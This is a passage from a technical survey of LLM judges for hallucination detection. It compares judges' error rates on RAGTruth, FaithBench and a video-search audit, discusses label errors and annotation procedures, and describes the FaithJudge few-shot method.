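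*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* gives the clearest result for a 2026 model. It includes 2,675 RAGTruth responses from all three tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had almost the same balanced accuracy as two of the cheaper decision models, which return a probability for each verdict and write no text, but their errors were very different. The last column is calculated from the error rates. Human annotators labeled 35% of the responses as hallucinated.

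| Judge | Hallucinations missed | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Share of all responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.65% | 52% |
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.66% | 26% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.53% | 37% |

GPT-6 Sol found nearly all the hallucinations, but more than a third of its flags were wrong according to the labels. Those false flags might be acceptable when screening answers before publication, but they would make the judge greatly overestimate how often a model hallucinates.

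GPT-6 Sol's score is no higher than the 85.1% that GPT-4o reached on RAGTruth summaries, but the newer test includes two other tasks and its prompt asked for a verdict without any explanation, so the scores don't show that judges have stopped improving. The task alone can make a large difference. In *MuninAI* (2026), a small fine-tuned detector checked on 120 RAGTruth responses had an AUROC of 0.950 on question answering but only 0.708 and 0.723 on the other two tasks. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated item as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is guessing. The wording of the question also matters. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), jev's AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.788 with a generic question and 0.880 with one about faithfulness.

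Errors in the labels also limit how high any judge can score. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's labels with a refined version and finds 676 cases where the original annotators marked nothing but the refined labels include at least one hallucination. Under the original labels, correctly flagging one of these cases counts as a false alarm, so strict judges like GPT-6 Sol score too low and lenient ones too high. Annotating such text is hard even for trained people. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), individual annotators were about 77% accurate after two rounds of training, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

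GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence did not reliably identify its errors. Across all five types of hallucination in the decision-model study, it reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. Having a person review only the less confident verdicts would therefore miss most of the errors. The decision models' confidence was somewhat more useful. Passing pplx's least confident cases to a second decision model raised balanced accuracy on RAGTruth to 84.6%, at a small fraction of GPT-6 Sol's cost.

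### Three judges on claims from video search

In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) used LLM judges to evaluate a deployed product, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can search YouTube and cite specific videos for the claims in its answers. They collected 11,943 of these claims on medical, economic and general topics. Three zero-shot judges (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) then assessed whether the cited video's transcript, title, description and upload date supported each claim.

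Two people checked separate samples of about 100 claims. The table shows how often each judge agreed with them.

| Compared with | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 (102 claims) | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Annotator 2 (101 claims) | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

Every judge agreed less with the first annotator than with the second, by 5 to 12 points. Some of the gap may come from differences between the claims in the two samples, and some comes from the annotators' standards. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, which the researchers attribute to the model judging exaggeration more strictly. The two annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled, so a judge with 90% agreement matches one annotator about as often as the other annotator does.

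These figures probably make the judges look better at finding unsupported claims than they are. The researchers balanced both samples so that Gemini 3 Flash had flagged about half of the claims, although it flagged only 3.8% to 6.0% of the full set, depending on the topic. The annotator found nothing wrong with the 50 claims that Gemini passed in the second sample, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6% among the claims it passed. Because Gemini passed about 95% of all the claims, it could be missing as many unsupported claims as it catches.

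The judges' estimates of the product's reliability also differed widely. Grok flagged 3.7% to 6.5% of claims, close to Gemini's figures, but GPT-5.2 flagged 12.2% to 18.7%. Between 60% and 66% of GPT-5.2's flags were for overstatement. Without those, its highest rate, for general topics, would fall from 18.7% to about 7%, much nearer to the other two. So the gap comes mostly from how strictly each judge flags overstatement, even though all three received the same written definition of it.

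A transcript also leaves out some of what a video shows, so a judge that reads only the transcript can reasonably reject a claim that the video supports. When the researchers let Gemini 3 Flash watch the videos for a smaller, balanced sample, roughly a quarter of the claims it had judged unsupported from the transcripts turned out to have support, for example in on-screen graphics.

### Where the errors come from

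Researchers often explain judges' mistakes by pointing to individual cases, which are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one thing and measures the effect. Of the five explanations below, the two best tested are that judges rely on their own knowledge and that some are too lenient.

**Dropped hedges.** A response can repeat a source's claim but turn "may" into "is" or leave out a qualification. One video in the audit said that a faulty gene causes about 40% of cases of retinoblastoma, an eye cancer, and that the fault can be "both inherited and acquired". Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer attributed about 40% of cases to an inherited mutation. All three judges rejected this claim, but Grok accepted a similar one, which said that nail abnormalities in a genetic disorder become less severe from the thumb to the other fingers. The source said that they become less frequent.

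People overlook such changes too. Of the 3,540 hallucinated passages that the refined RAGTruth labels add, 621 are inferences stated as fact. This evidence, like GPT-5.2's disagreement with the first annotator, shows that overstatement is a common source of dispute. It is plausible that a missing hedge causes a judge to fail, but this evidence doesn't show it. To test that, researchers would have to delete a single "may" from faithful responses and count how many verdicts change.

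**Merged entities.** A response can attach a true statement to the wrong person or place. In another of the audit's examples, a video described Western accusations of authoritarianism against Tajikistan, and the answer applied them to Turkmenistan. All three judges rejected the claim, although a judge could easily miss this error because nearly every word of the claim has a match in the source. GPT-5.2 labelled it unverifiable, while the other two correctly labelled it a contradiction.

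Some of FaithBench's source passages combine information about two unrelated people in the same profession to trick the models writing the summaries. Bao and colleagues do not report separately how well judges handle these passages, so the explanation that merged entities are especially hard for judges is also only plausible.

A judge may accept a claim because it matches what the judge learned in training, even though the source doesn't mention it. *Just Ask Jev* gives an example from RAGTruth in which a response added "which killed 224 people". The figure was not in the source, and the judge missed it. Under *RAGTruth*'s rules, such a detail is a hallucination even if it's true, partly because a model's knowledge may be out of date.

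*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports experimental evidence of this for short answers. Researchers gave judges a question, an answer and a reference answer, then swapped the reference for a different one. The judges were supposed to use the new reference, but they became less accurate. The loss almost disappeared when the new reference matched the judge's own knowledge, so the judges could evidently do the comparison but failed when the reference conflicted with what they knew.

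The experiment does not exactly match summary checking, because its references contradict the judge's own knowledge, whereas the source in the example above simply did not address the claim. The same habit probably applies in both cases. Ding and colleagues' finding that judges mostly passed sentences that need outside knowledge supports this. But not every judge behaves this way, as GPT-5.4 was strict in the tests by Valjakka and colleagues. *Task Matters* (2025) finds cases of GPT-4o relying on its own knowledge as a judge and suggests that stronger models may be worse. Its evidence for GPT-5.2 comes from the model's answers to questions where its memory and the supplied text conflict, not from its verdicts as a judge.

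A judge that forms an overall impression of a response could miss a single wrong detail among many accurate sentences. In one RAGTruth case, the source gave a total of 100 people, but the response said "100 passengers and 5 crew". The original human annotators missed the error.

If this were the main problem, checking each part separately should help. It did in Jacovi and colleagues' comparison, where GPT-4o caught far more unfaithful responses with a strict sentence-by-sentence prompt. But that prompt was also worded more strictly, so we can't credit the gain to splitting alone. In Tamber and colleagues' results, splitting raised the small Llama's average but lowered GPT-4o's. The evidence that splitting helps is fairly good for fine-tuned detectors on FaithBench, where only the splitting changed, and mixed for large LLM judges. A direct test would insert the same error into correct texts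 of different lengths.

Some judges approve most of what they read. The most extreme result comes from programming education rather than hallucination evaluation. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), LLMs checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The LLMs recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Several results on hallucination also show judges being too lenient. The zero-shot judges on FaithBench missed far more hallucinations than they falsely reported. In the video audit, Grok passed 14 claims that the first annotator rejected and flagged only 6 that the annotator accepted. On QAGS-C, GPT-5 Mini was alone in passing 11 disputed summaries, and the reviewers overruled it on all 11. Weaker models may be more lenient. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 found many more unsupported additions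 than Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the same responses, and attributes the difference mostly to the smaller model's leniency.

These are measurements of real errors, so the tendency is well established for those judges and tasks, but it doesn't hold in general. GPT-6 Sol's errors on RAGTruth were mostly false alarms. So were those of Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model that *LEMON* (2026) used to label RAGTruth-style responses. *LEMON* found that the model rarely missed a clear hallucination but flagged too much, especially in question answering and descriptions written from structured data.

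*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about the cause. The researchers kept a set of answers to questions about videos fixed and changed only the examples in the judge's prompt. When three of the four examples were accepted answers, the acceptance rate of the judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people's. When three of the four were rejected answers, its rate stayed close to theirs. The researchers think the judge already leaned towards accepting answers, and the mostly accepted examples pushed it further. But they did not measure this lean directly, and with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as people did.

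## Collecting human-annotated examples and checking the labels

A few-shot judge needs human-labelled examples, and researchers need human labels to test any judge. Labelling is slow because someone has to read a source and a response and mark what the source doesn't support. FaithJudge uses annotations from two datasets, FaithBench and RAGTruth. FaithBench is much smaller, but it focuses on hard cases and its annotators explained their decisions.

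### Building FaithBench

Bao and colleagues started from Vectara's leaderboard, which already had summaries of the same passages by dozens of models. They picked ten models from eight families, mostly the smallest in each family's latest generation, because more people use small, cheap models. Every passage in FaithBench therefore has ten summaries, and FaithJudge depends on this.

Software already catches obvious errors, so the team wanted human annotators to spend their time on less obvious ones. The team kept the 115 passages with the most summaries that the detectors described in the previous section disagreed on.

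About half of the eleven annotators were graduate students and the rest were machine learning engineers, and most already worked on hallucination detection. A pilot of 30 summaries, each from a different passage, exposed two problems. Many passages about sport used European terms that the annotators didn't know, and some passages contradicted themselves because of how earlier datasets had assembled them. The team checked all the passages and removed the affected ones, which left 800 summaries. This made the labels cleaner, but it probably also left fewer sources that require specialist knowledge, and LLM judges will be used on such sources in practice.

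The annotators then worked through 16 batches of 50 summaries. Three people annotated most batches, and two annotated the rest. In each summary, they marked every span of text that was or might be a hallucination, labeled it and wrote a note explaining why. The team also encouraged them to link each span to the relevant part of the passage, if there was one. That part can be hard to find because modern models paraphrase so much, so the team built a tool that highlights the sentences in the passage closest in meaning to the selected span.

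Annotations of the library summary from the first section might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Marked span | Linked text in the notice | Label | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 July" | "4 June" | Unwanted | The notice gives a different date. |
| "The repairs cost £200,000" | None | Unwanted | The notice doesn't mention the cost. |

In one real case, GPT-4o summarized a passage made of two unrelated sentences, one about "Hourglass", a song by the electronic duo Disclosure, and the other about *Hourglass*, an album by James Taylor. The summary wrongly placed the song on the album. Both names appear in the passage, so a reader given only the label "hallucinated" would have to work out what was wrong. A marked span and a one-line note make the error obvious.

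The annotators first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in a second round. Bao and colleagues encouraged them to keep their original labels if they were confident.

### Unwanted, Benign and Questionable

FaithBench has three labels for a marked span. Unwanted is for clear hallucinations that contradict the passage, or that have no support in it and are not factual either. Benign is for clear hallucinations that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so that a reader would accept or even welcome them. Questionable is for cases where the answer may depend on whom you ask. A summary with no marked spans is "consistent". These examples come from the annotators' instructions, some of them shortened or reworded:

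| Label | Passage | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | The Earth was believed flat. | The Earth was flat. |
| Unwanted | I ordered a pizza from downstairs. | The pizza is yummy. |
| Benign | President Biden visited Japan today. | Joe Biden was in Japan today. |
| Benign | 23% of a university's students are minorities, and its international students come from 90 nations. | The university has a diverse student body. |
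| Questionable | A train arrived 2 hours 45 minutes behind schedule. | The delay was nearly 3 hours. |

Under the instructions, annotators should not confuse "faithful" with "factual", but the labels still depend partly on factual correctness. To choose between Benign and Unwanted for an unsupported claim, an annotator has to know or find out whether it is true. If nobody can check the £200,000 in the library summary, for example, the definitions don't determine which label it should get. If the figure turns out to be right, it is still unclear whether a reader would welcome it.

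What counts as common knowledge also varies. Bao and colleagues admit that the Biden example assumes most people in the world know the American president's first name.

### How far the annotators agreed

Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, but it also works when some items have two annotators and others have three. Each annotator's label for a summary was the worst label they had given to any span in it, with the labels ranked from best to worst as consistent, Benign, Questionable and Unwanted.

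| Labels compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent against Unwanted | 0.748 |
| Consistent or Benign against Unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or Benign, Questionable, Unwanted (three classes) | 0.58 |

A common rule of thumb is that an agreement score of 0.8 is reliable and about 0.67 is the lowest usable value. By that standard, annotators agreed fairly well about the clear cases, but the three-class labels are too uncertain to treat as fact. If a judge labels a span Benign and an annotator labeled it Questionable, the judge may be no more wrong than the annotator.

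Even these figures make the labels look more reliable than they are, because they appear to describe agreement after the discussion. Bao and colleagues report that alpha in the first round could be as low as 0, although most of the annotators were specialists. They don't give a first-round average, so it isn't clear how typical this was. Discussion can correct an oversight, such as a wrong date that only one person noticed, but it can also let the more persuasive person win. Either way, the final alpha measures how far the annotators converged, not how well a new annotator working alone would match them.

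When annotators still disagree, a rule must combine their two or three labels into one. Bao and colleagues use the worst label any annotator gave, while Tamber and colleagues use the most severe label a majority gave. The first row below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Rule | Unwanted | Questionable | Benign | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst label from any annotator | 424 | 77 | 74 | 175 |
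| Most severe majority label | 396 | 67 | 84 | 203 |

Taking the worst label makes sense if annotators mostly err by overlooking things. Once everyone has seen and discussed the disputed span, a lone objection is more likely to be a real difference of opinion, so the majority rule seems fairer.

The reported size of FaithBench also differs between papers. The first preprint, from October 2024, has 66 passages and 660 summaries. The version published in 2025, which Tamber and colleagues use, has 75 passages and 750 summaries. Both start from the same 800 summaries and drop passages with stray image captions or advertisements, so the later version evidently kept nine more passages, though neither paper explains why. The preprint's percentages for individual models are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests those results covered only 61 passages.

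The agreement figures barely changed between versions (0.749 and 0.582 in the later one). However, the published version says the 0.679 figure comes from a three-way comparison of consistent, Benign and Unwanted, while the preprint says it comes from a two-way comparison. One of the descriptions is probably a mistake, since the number is identical in both.

### RAGTruth

*RAGTruth* is far larger, with 17,790 responses from six models that each responded to the same 2,965 sources. Annotators found hallucinations in 43% of the responses. The sources are split about evenly between three tasks (answers, summaries and business descriptions). The researchers sampled sources at random within each task and did not look for hard cases, though they made the work easier by keeping only questions about daily life and a few fields of business data.

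The annotators came from a professional vendor, had degrees in English, communications or similar subjects, and earned $25 an hour. Each saw a source with all six responses on one page and marked the hallucinated spans. They labeled each span as either a conflict with the source or added baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. In one evident conflict, the source gave 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for ultrasound pictures, but the response gave 20 to 32 weeks.

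*RAGTruth* counts two kinds of output as hallucinations but gives each an extra mark, so users with a more lenient standard can filter them out without new annotation. The first is an addition that may be true, such as saying a restaurant accepts credit cards when the source doesn't mention payment. The second is when the model treats an empty data field as a "no". An advantage over FaithBench's Benign label is that annotators don't have to decide whether a reader would welcome the addition.

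Two people independently labelled every response, and a third reviewed those where their labels differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, before correcting for chance. If each annotator flagged about 43% of responses, they would agree on 51% by chance, and kappa for whole responses would be roughly 0.83. That is higher than FaithBench's figures, as expected when many of the cases are easy.

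But two annotators can agree because they have both missed the same thing. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the source of the refined RAGTruth labels in the previous section, had two new annotators independently review 408 of the question-answering and summary responses. The new labels had 865 hallucinated spans, up from 86 in the original labels. A stricter standard or shorter spans could explain some of the increase, but the original annotators must also have missed many hallucinations.

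### Approved summaries that contain errors

Many older benchmarks have a single human label for each summary. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, but annotators may not apply that rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) propose in *Averaging Bias* that people often approve a summary if most of it is right.

Suppose each of a summary's n sentences gets a score x, which is 1 if the source supports it and 0 if not. The strict rule and the mean rule combine the scores differently:

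- strict = min(x₁, …, xₙ)
- mean = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

A three-sentence summary with one error scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under the mean rule. Zhang and colleagues had five open LLMs judge every sentence in four benchmarks to find out which rule human labels resemble. They then correlated the combined score from each rule with the human label for the whole summary.

However, errors by the LLM judges affect the strict rule more than the mean. If a judge gets one sentence in ten wrong, it will fail about 59% of faithful summaries that are 8.5 sentences long, the average in one of the benchmarks, while the mean would fall only slightly. Zhang and colleagues therefore derived how accurate a judge has to be for the comparison to work, and had a person label 492 sentences to check the judges' accuracy. All five judges were accurate enough by this test.

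The correlations below are for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five judges. The last two columns cover summaries that humans had labelled faithful but in which all five judges flagged at least one sentence. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of these per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Correlation, strict rule | Correlation, mean rule | Human-approved summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as wrong |
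|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval summaries | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The mean rule fitted better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, but for only three of the five on the other two benchmarks. Most of the gaps are small compared with their uncertainty, except on HaluEval, which has 20,000 examples. But HaluEval is also the weakest evidence about annotators, because its labels record how each text was made rather than how people read it. Its hallucinations come from prompting a model to produce them, so *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* does not list it among the benchmarks with human-verified labels.

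A small lead for the mean rule also doesn't rule out that many of a benchmark's labels follow an averaging rule. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the lead was only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels did.

The manual review is more convincing than the correlations. Across the four benchmarks, the annotator confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as wrong, and 37 of those 61 were outside HaluEval. Human approval therefore does not guarantee that every sentence is supported. Whether people were averaging is less certain, because an annotator who forgives a small error and one who never notices it produce the same label. Asking for a label on every sentence should help in both cases, but it won't catch everything. On two datasets where humans had labelled individual sentences, Zhang and colleagues still found approved sentences that contained unsupported claims.

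### Relabelling with help from models

A quick way to find wrong labels is to check the examples where capable models disagree with the label. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* does this with two models. When both disagreed with the original label, human reviewers agreed with the models in 71% of cases on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. The published percentages correspond to 15 of 21 cases and 55 of 63.

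The reviewers sided with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where the label was "faithful" and both models found a hallucination, but in only 27 of the 40 where the label was "hallucinated" and both models found none. This fits the other evidence that annotators overlook errors, and it suggests that a model's judgment is more useful when it identifies a specific flaw than when it finds none.

However, the procedure favoured the models. The reviewers saw the original label, the models' reasons and the exact words that the models objected to. Each reviewer used their own definition of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, the original label, the two models and the two reviewers each got one vote. When the models agreed with each other, their side always won three to two, because the reviewers were split. The researchers don't report how many cases went to a vote, but it was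 probably a small number, because the reviewers independently reached the same verdict on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases.

The original SummEval labels were also unusually strict. Three experts rated each summary's consistency from 1 to 5, and a summary counted as faithful only if all three gave it a 5. Some of the summaries whose "hallucinated" labels the reviewers overturned may have been labeled that way only because one expert gave them a 4.

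Yu and colleagues used a similar method to refine the labels for 2,675 RAGTruth responses. An LLM flagged the 1,546 responses where its judgment differed from the original annotation, and two of the researchers independently reviewed each one. The refined labels identified 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the originals. The researchers also checked a random 70 of the responses where the LLM and the original label agreed, and found more than 98% of those labels correct. That is reassuring, but the sample is small, and reviewers who expect a label to be right may not check it carefully.

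### Which people did the labelling

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on who wrote the labels. In SummEval, a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers labeled the same 1,600 summaries. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had one LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, rate every summary on four qualities and compared its ratings with each panel's. The correlation, averaged over the four qualities, was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers.

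The quality closest to faithfulness is consistency with the source, and there the contrast was even sharper:

| Consistency ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge and expert panel | 0.605 |
| Judge and crowdworker panel | 0.025 |
| Expert panel and crowdworker panel | 0.006 |
| One expert and the other experts | 0.934 |
| One crowdworker and the other crowdworkers | 0.628 |

The crowdworkers agreed with each other fairly well, so their ratings weren't just noise, but they were consistently rating something different from what the experts rated. Their scores varied with the source article and showed no detectable difference between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries. The experts' scores did separate the systems, which is a good reason to use the experts' ratings when comparing systems. From the smallest judge tested to one 64 times its size, agreement with the experts rose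 from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowdworkers stayed close to zero.

Expertise may not be the whole explanation. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously. Narayanan notes that the experts' agreement (alpha) was 0.41 in the first round, slightly below the crowdworkers' 0.49, and 0.71 in the second. Few datasets have two panels, so nobody knows how often panels disagree like this. But high agreement within one panel evidently doesn't mean that the panel measured the right thing.

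### What an annotation procedure needs

The most important change is to have annotators label each sentence, or each claim if there is money for it, and to calculate the whole response's label from those labels by a fixed rule. Annotators then can't approve a response just because most of it is right. Having them mark spans and write notes is also worth the extra effort, because a reviewer can check a specific objection much faster than a label alone.

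Annotators should first label the examples independently, and the researchers should keep those labels after any discussion. Publishing the agreement before and after discussion would show how much of the final agreement came from discussion. FaithBench's reports give only limited information about this.

Two annotators are a sensible minimum, and it helps to add more when they disagree. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* describes a practical scheme for labeling a set of question-answering responses. Two people label each sentence, two more join if they disagree, and another two join if no three of the four agree. After the first third of the data, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's error rate, removed the least accurate annotators, and had three people label the rest.

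Such a scheme stops as soon as two people agree, so it misses cases where both are wrong. In this project, single annotators were right about 77% of the time and agreeing pairs 89% (see the previous section). If their errors had been independent, agreeing pairs would have been right at least 92% of the time, so people seem to make some of the same mistakes. A random sample of the agreed cases should therefore be checked again too.

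Models can help find labels worth reviewing, but reviewers should first decide without seeing the model's verdict or the original label. They can then read the model's explanation for disagreeing with the original label and say whether it changes their minds, which would also measure how much the explanation sways them. None of the relabelling efforts above did this. Models' votes should not count towards the final label if researchers will use that label to test models.

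Labels produced entirely by an LLM are an even worse test of a judge. In *Rethinking Evaluation*, a few-shot judge scored an F1 of 0.69 against human labels and 0.93 against labels that the same model had apparently produced without the examples. The judge was no better in the second comparison, so the higher score mostly shows that the model's outputs were consistent with each other.

Label errors may matter less in a pool that only supplies examples. In the same experiments, making 15% of the labels wrong before drawing the few-shot examples left the judge's F1 almost unchanged. But the examples hadn't improved the judge even before the labels were changed, so there was little benefit to lose. A wrong label could do more harm where the examples strongly influence the verdict, as they are meant to in FaithJudge.

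Researchers should also report who the annotators were and what they were told. Ideally, they should also have a second, different panel label a small sample of the same examples. If the panels disagree as badly as SummEval's did, collecting more labels from either panel won't fix the problem, and the researchers need to find out what each panel thought it was rating.

Finally, some cases have no agreed answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) uses disagreements between models and labels to find doubtful items in fact-checking benchmarks. After people confirm them, it corrects the clear mistakes and moves the ambiguous items to a separate set. Tamber and colleagues similarly test judges only on FaithBench's Unwanted and consistent summaries. This makes the scores easier to interpret but excludes 151 of the 750 summaries, the ones users are most likely to argue about.

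## Judging a new response with annotated responses to the same source

FaithJudge is an LLM judge that is given human annotations of other models' responses to the same source before it assesses a new one. People therefore label a fixed set of responses once, and the judge can then assess any number of new ones. Tamber and colleagues developed the method at Vectara because zero-shot judges and the company's own detector, HHEM, both did poorly on FaithBench.

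### What the judge reads

The prompt contains the source, several annotated responses to it, and the new response. For the library notice from the first section, it might look like this (the wording and layout are invented):

> Article: [the notice]
>
> Summary A: "Millbrook library shut in March for roof repairs. It reopens on 4 July. The repairs cost £200,000."
> Annotations: "4 July" is Unwanted (the article has "4 June"). "The repairs cost £200,000" is Unwanted (the article doesn't mention the cost).
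>
> Summary B: "Millbrook library is closed for roof repairs until 4 June."
> Annotations: none.
>
> Summary to judge: "Millbrook library closed in March while builders replaced its roof. It reopens on 4 June."
>
> Using the annotated summaries as a guide, decide whether the last summary is consistent with the article.

The annotations alert the judge to the date and the cost. The new summary gets the date right and leaves out the cost, but it describes a repair as a replacement, an error no annotation covers. The judge still has to compare the summary with the article to find that error.

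Real prompts are longer because they include, along with the new summary of a FaithBench passage, all ten summaries of that passage that Bao and colleagues had people annotate. Each marked span has its label (Unwanted, Benign or Questionable) and a reference to the relevant part of the passage. According to Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025), the description published with the code, the prompt also includes the annotators' brief notes. The judge explains its reasoning and then classifies the new summary as consistent or inconsistent.

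### A verdict on a Grok-3 summary

In their conference poster, Tamber and colleagues show FaithJudge's verdict on a summary by Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The source is a CNN article about an explosion at a plant in Zhangzhou, China, that makes the chemical paraxylene. The judge called the summary inconsistent and gave three reasons:

| Article | Grok-3's summary |
|---|---|
| Paraxylene is "reportedly carcinogenic" | It is "a carcinogenic chemical" |
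| The plant "was slated for xiamen", until a backlash led the government to move it | The plant "was relocated from Xiamen" |
| There were "no reports of casualties or toxic leaks" after an explosion in 2013 | There were "no casualties or leaks" |

The change to "carcinogenic" is the most serious because the summary states as fact what the article only passes on as a report. Tamber and colleagues add that, as far as they know, there isn't enough evidence to say that paraxylene causes cancer in people or animals. If they are right, the summary is factually incorrect as well as unfaithful to the article.

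The sentence about the 2013 explosion also drops a hedge, though fewer readers would mind. The objection about Xiamen is the weakest of the three. "Slated" implies that the plant was only planned for that city, but the article then says that the government decided to "relocate the factory", so Grok-3's reading is understandable. Although the judge wrote that the deviations might be minor, a strict verdict is fair because Vectara instructs every model it tests to rely only on the passage and infer nothing beyond it.

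This is the kind of subtle error that the zero-shot judges often missed on FaithBench. But the poster doesn't include the annotated summaries that the judge read, or a zero-shot verdict on the same summary, so the example can't show that the annotations changed the judge's verdict.

### The leave-one-out test

Tamber and colleagues tested the method on FaithBench, which has ten annotated summaries of each passage. They gave the judge nine of a passage's summaries with their annotations, asked for a verdict on the tenth, and compared that verdict with the human label. They repeated this for every summary of all 75 passages, which gave 750 verdicts. They based the main scores on only the 599 summaries that a majority of annotators had labelled Unwanted (396) or consistent (203).

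The table compares each judge's balanced accuracy with its best score from the three zero-shot prompts described earlier. For o3-mini-high (OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting), the last two columns come from the published counts. For the other judges, they are approximate because they are calculated from the published balanced accuracy and macro F1.

| Judge | Best zero-shot score | With nine annotated summaries | Unwanted summaries caught | Consistent summaries wrongly flagged |
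|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 68.8% | 84.0% | 81% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% | 94% | 35% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% | 86% | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% | 81% | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% | 56% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% | at least 75% | more than half |

Five of the six judges improved by 9 to 15 points when given annotated examples. With them, even Qwen-2.5 7B beat every zero-shot judge, including models that far outperformed it without examples. The 15-point gain for o3-mini-high is much too large to be chance, although ten summaries of the same passage are not independent tests.

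The judges still made different errors. GPT-4o caught nearly all the Unwanted summaries but also flagged about a third of the consistent ones. o3-mini-high missed more but raised far fewer false alarms. Someone screening summaries before publication might prefer GPT-4o, despite its lower balanced accuracy.

Tamber and colleagues chose o3-mini-high as FaithJudge's standard judge because of this result. When the best of several judges is picked by its score, that score usually overstates its performance a little. The overstatement is probably small here because o3-mini-high led the next judge by 4.5 points.

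### How the headline figure depends on the labels

The full results for o3-mini-high show what the 84.0% leaves out:

| Human label | Judge: consistent | Judge: inconsistent | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 74 | 322 | 81.3% |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 | 56.7% |
| Benign | 50 | 34 | 40.5% |
| Consistent | 176 | 27 | 13.3% |

Sensitivity is 322 of 396, or 81.3%, and specificity is 176 of 203, or 86.7%. The headline figure is their average, 84.0%. The judge flags responses more often when annotators rated them more severe, which is reassuring, but the headline figure leaves out the two middle rows.

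An evaluator who wants strict faithfulness would count every unsupported addition as a hallucination, even a welcome one. Under that definition, the judge catches 394 of 547 hallucinated summaries (322 + 38 + 34), so its sensitivity falls to 72.0%. The next table also includes the grouping from the original FaithBench test, which counted Benign summaries as faithful.

| Counted as hallucinated | Counted as faithful | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
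|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Consistent | 81.3% | 86.7% | 84.0% |
| Unwanted, Questionable | Consistent, Benign | 77.8% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Unwanted, Questionable, Benign | Consistent | 72.0% | 86.7% | 79.4% |

So the method is about five points less accurate when it has to judge cases that people disagree about, but it is still more accurate than zero-shot judging. When Tamber and colleagues counted all three labels as hallucinations, the same model scored 65.2% zero-shot and 77.6% with annotated examples on the 72 passages their leaderboard uses.

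Tamber and colleagues also asked the judge to choose between consistent, Benign and Unwanted. It labeled only 10 of the 84 Benign summaries correctly, calling 51 consistent and 23 Unwanted. It also labeled 35 summaries Benign that the annotators had put in other groups. The judge evidently couldn't learn this distinction from nine examples, and Tamber and colleagues use FaithJudge only for yes-or-no verdicts. People had trouble with the same distinction, so in some of these cases the label may be wrong rather than the judge. They also noticed some plainly wrong annotations in FaithBench, which would lower any judge's score.

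FaithJudge flagged 421 of the 750 summaries, slightly more than the 396 that annotators had labelled Unwanted, because the Benign, Questionable and consistent summaries it flagged outnumbered the Unwanted ones it missed. Tamber and colleagues nevertheless say that it tends to flag too few summaries, and for three of the ten models (Command-R, Mistral and Qwen) it did flag fewer than the annotators had labelled Unwanted.

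### Results on RAGTruth

FaithBench contains only summaries, so Tamber and colleagues added responses to up to 150 sources from each of RAGTruth's three tasks. RAGTruth has six annotated responses for each source, so the judge sees five examples in the leave-one-out test. The table shows balanced accuracy. The zero-shot column is for o3-mini-high with the Jacovi prompt, and the other columns are for three models using FaithJudge.

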